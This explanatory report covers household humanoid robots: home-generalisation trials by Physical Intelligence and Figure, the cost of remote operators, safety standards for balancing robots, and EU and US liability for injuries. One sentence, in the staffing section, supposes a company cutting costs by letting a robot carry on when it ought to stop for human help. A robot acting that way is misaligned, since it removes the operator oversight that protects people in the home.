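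### Why every home is a new environment

A robot's developers can map a warehouse once and use the map for years, but even a robot that has learned one home well faces a new arrangement after a birthday party. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes a living room as a place where objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape when the robot handles them. The NESS's *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) adds children, pets and many breakable objects.

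Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tests whether a robot can learn enough from some homes to work in others. The researchers trained the company's vision-language-action model (VLA) on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in roughly 100 homes and similar settings, along with data from other robots and the web. They then had it clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, where it put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and put things away in drawers.

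Versions of the model trained on data from more locations, ranging from 3 to 104, generally performed better in new homes. The version trained on all 104 did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. So for these chores, training in about a hundred varied homes could replace training in the home where the robot will work.

That does not mean the robot was reliable, because the researchers scored its progress through each task and it could do fairly well without finishing. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Its arm could block its view of the spill it was wiping. Sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer several times instead of continuing the task.

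### The 2026 test in 30 homes

Figure, another Californian robotics company, published a stricter test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid do three chores in them using a new model, Helix 2.5. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the data it used to teach the chores. Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the results:

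| Chore | What counted as success | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and blanket in place, blanket flat | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure, so all 237 successes came without such help. But people still had to be ready to stop the robot, and the success counts do not show how many failures were safety interventions and how many were harmless, such as a toy left on the floor.

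Much of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour. Without that stage, the same system completed only 35 of 420 attempts. The robot also learned to recover from some of its mistakes. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes it stepping back, changing its stance or walking round to the other side of the bed to finish the job.

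The all-or-nothing rule understates how well the robot performs each step. If every toy is equally likely to go in the basket, and one miss does not affect the next, a 40 per cent chance of collecting all 14 toys means about a 94 per cent chance for each. An owner might be happy to pick up the last toy, but one who wants the robot to finish all three chores would see that on only about one day in six at these rates.

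The homes were new to the robot, but Figure had already taught it each chore elsewhere and used a separate version of the model for each one. The average is taken across 30 homes, with fewer than five attempts per chore in each, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would do in any one of them.

GigaAI, a Chinese company, has begun testing 100 of its wheeled SeeLight S1 robots in homes, according to *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026). One of them served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes. A trial of that size could show how often people help the robots, a figure that is missing for NEO, if GigaAI records and publishes it.

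### One operator at six o'clock

If a household robot needs two minutes of remote help in every half-hour chore and works alone for the other 28, the fan-out formula gives 28 / 2 + 1 = 15 robots per operator. Two minutes is an assumption, but it is plausible for a robot as good as Figure's. If an operator took five minutes to correct each of the 183 failed attempts, the help would average 2.2 minutes per chore.

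An operator who connects to an unfamiliar kitchen also has to work out where everything is. If that takes a minute each time, the number of robots one operator can supervise falls from 15 to about 10. If the operator has to control the robot for the whole chore, as in the Wall Street Journal's test, it falls to one.

Whether operators control the robot throughout a chore or only help briefly largely decides whether the business can work. If an operator costs $30 an hour and a household wants one half-hour chore a day, full remote control takes 15 hours a month and costs $450, nearly all of the $499 subscription. Two minutes of help per chore takes one hour a month and costs $30. 1X therefore has a strong reason to reduce human help, but it could do so by improving the robot or by letting it continue when it should stop for human help.

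Suppose the company has 1,500 customers who each want one chore done a day. Together they need 3,000 minutes of operator help. If they spread the chores evenly over ten hours, five operators are enough, provided none is ever idle. If everyone wants the kitchen cleaned between six and half past six in the evening, the company needs 100 operators. With ten, the last customer would get help at about eleven at night.

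If the customers were spread evenly over four time zones, the peak would be lower, because 25 operators could cover six o'clock in each zone in turn. The company could also charge more for popular times or offer appointments, as 1X plans to do with its Experts.

Waymo could not schedule the surge in requests for help during the San Francisco blackout, and its waiting cars blocked traffic. A kitchen robot can stop more easily, because a half-cleaned kitchen can usually wait. But appointments with operators work only for help that someone can predict. A robot that gets stuck halfway through a familiar chore needs unscheduled help. It first has to notice that it is stuck, which failure detectors do less well on unfamiliar tasks. It also has to wait safely, for example by putting down a glass bowl before it calls for help.

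### Safety standards and the problem of balance

The main international standard for robots like NEO is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things or do other work around people. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

A robot that balances on two legs creates a problem for any such standard, because the usual way to make a machine safe in an emergency is to cut its power, and a standing humanoid without power falls over. A robot of NEO's size and weight would hit the floor with about as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 4.5 metres. NEO's soft body should make this less dangerous, but a baby on the floor would still be at risk. To stop safely, such a robot would probably have to sit or kneel first, which takes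 time and working motors.

ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance themselves. No such standard had been published as of August 2026, according to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026). The planned standard is for industrial robots, so it will not directly cover NEO in a home. Until a household version exists, manufacturers will have to justify their own solutions. Exponent recommends limiting the torque, speed and force of robots that work near people, which would help with collisions but not with falls.

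### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) contains rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027.

It defines a supervisory function as non-continuous remote monitoring by a person who receives information and alerts from the machine and can give it limited orders. Where this function is relevant, the supervisor may only stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and the machine must alert them to dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

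A 1X Expert who folds laundry through the robot does much more than this, so would presumably count as operating the machine rather than supervising it. A privacy setting that blurred too much would also conflict with the requirement to see the working area.

But the regulation may not apply to NEO. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, and 1X sells it for domestic use only. If a humanoid counts as a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it would come under the radio equipment rules and the general law on product safety, which do not require the supervisory function. The exclusion makes sense for a vacuum cleaner, but not for a robot that can lift 68 kilograms and be controlled by a stranger. The European Commission could settle the question in guidance before 1X begins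 selling outside the United States, which it plans to do from 2027.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will matter more to anyone in Europe injured by a household robot. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the EU market after that date. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

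Under both directives, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive makes clear that software is a product. A court judging whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later software update.

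The most important change for robots concerns evidence, because often only the company has the recordings that show what a robot did. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose it. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company that kept no record of who was controlling its robot would be taking a serious legal risk.

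The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data. It does not cover a breach of privacy alone, so an owner who objected to what an operator saw would have to rely on data protection law.

### Who would answer for an injury

The first NEO customers will be in the United States, where state law on defective products and negligence would apply if, for example, NEO knocked over a visitor while carrying a laundry basket.

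If NEO was working alone, the visitor's best claim is against 1X, for a defective design or an inadequate warning. As the Key Largo case showed, a manufacturer that could have foreseen the misuse can be partly liable even when the user was careless. The owner might share the blame for ignoring the instructions and letting the robot carry things around a toddler. In the EU, the claim against 1X would fall under the directive.

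If a 1X employee was controlling the robot, the visitor could claim that the employee was negligent. 1X would normally have to pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. If the operator worked for an outside contractor, 1X could more easily dispute liability. In Europe, an operator's careless movement is probably not a product defect. But the directive treats a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions as a component of that product, so a delay in the remote connection that causes an injury might count as a defect.

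If control was passing between the operator and NEO's software, liability depends on who was responsible for each. For example, the operator might end a session while NEO is leaning over with the basket, and NEO might then lose its balance under its own software's control. The visitor may not know whether to blame the operator or the software, but 1X is responsible for both, so the uncertainty affects the legal argument more than who pays.

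The situation is different when the owner is the operator, which 1X also allows, through a phone app and a VR headset. If an owner hands control back to the software at a bad moment, the owner can blame the software and 1X can blame the owner, and the record that would settle the dispute is probably on the company's servers. Britain's law on self-driving cars deals with this problem by setting a transition period and protecting the person taking over from blame for trouble the car had already caused. A similar rule would suit household robots. The robot could block any change of control until it was standing still with its hands empty, and the company could remain responsible until then.

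In its pre-order terms, 1X tries to limit its total liability, including for negligence, to the amount of the deposit, which Ynetnews reports is $200. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and the visitor with the broken wrist never agreed to the terms. Buyers also have to accept separate terms of sale when they complete the purchase. California law governs most of the pre-order terms, and courts there have long refused to let manufacturers use contracts to avoid strict liability for injuries from defective consumer goods. The EU directive forbids such limits.
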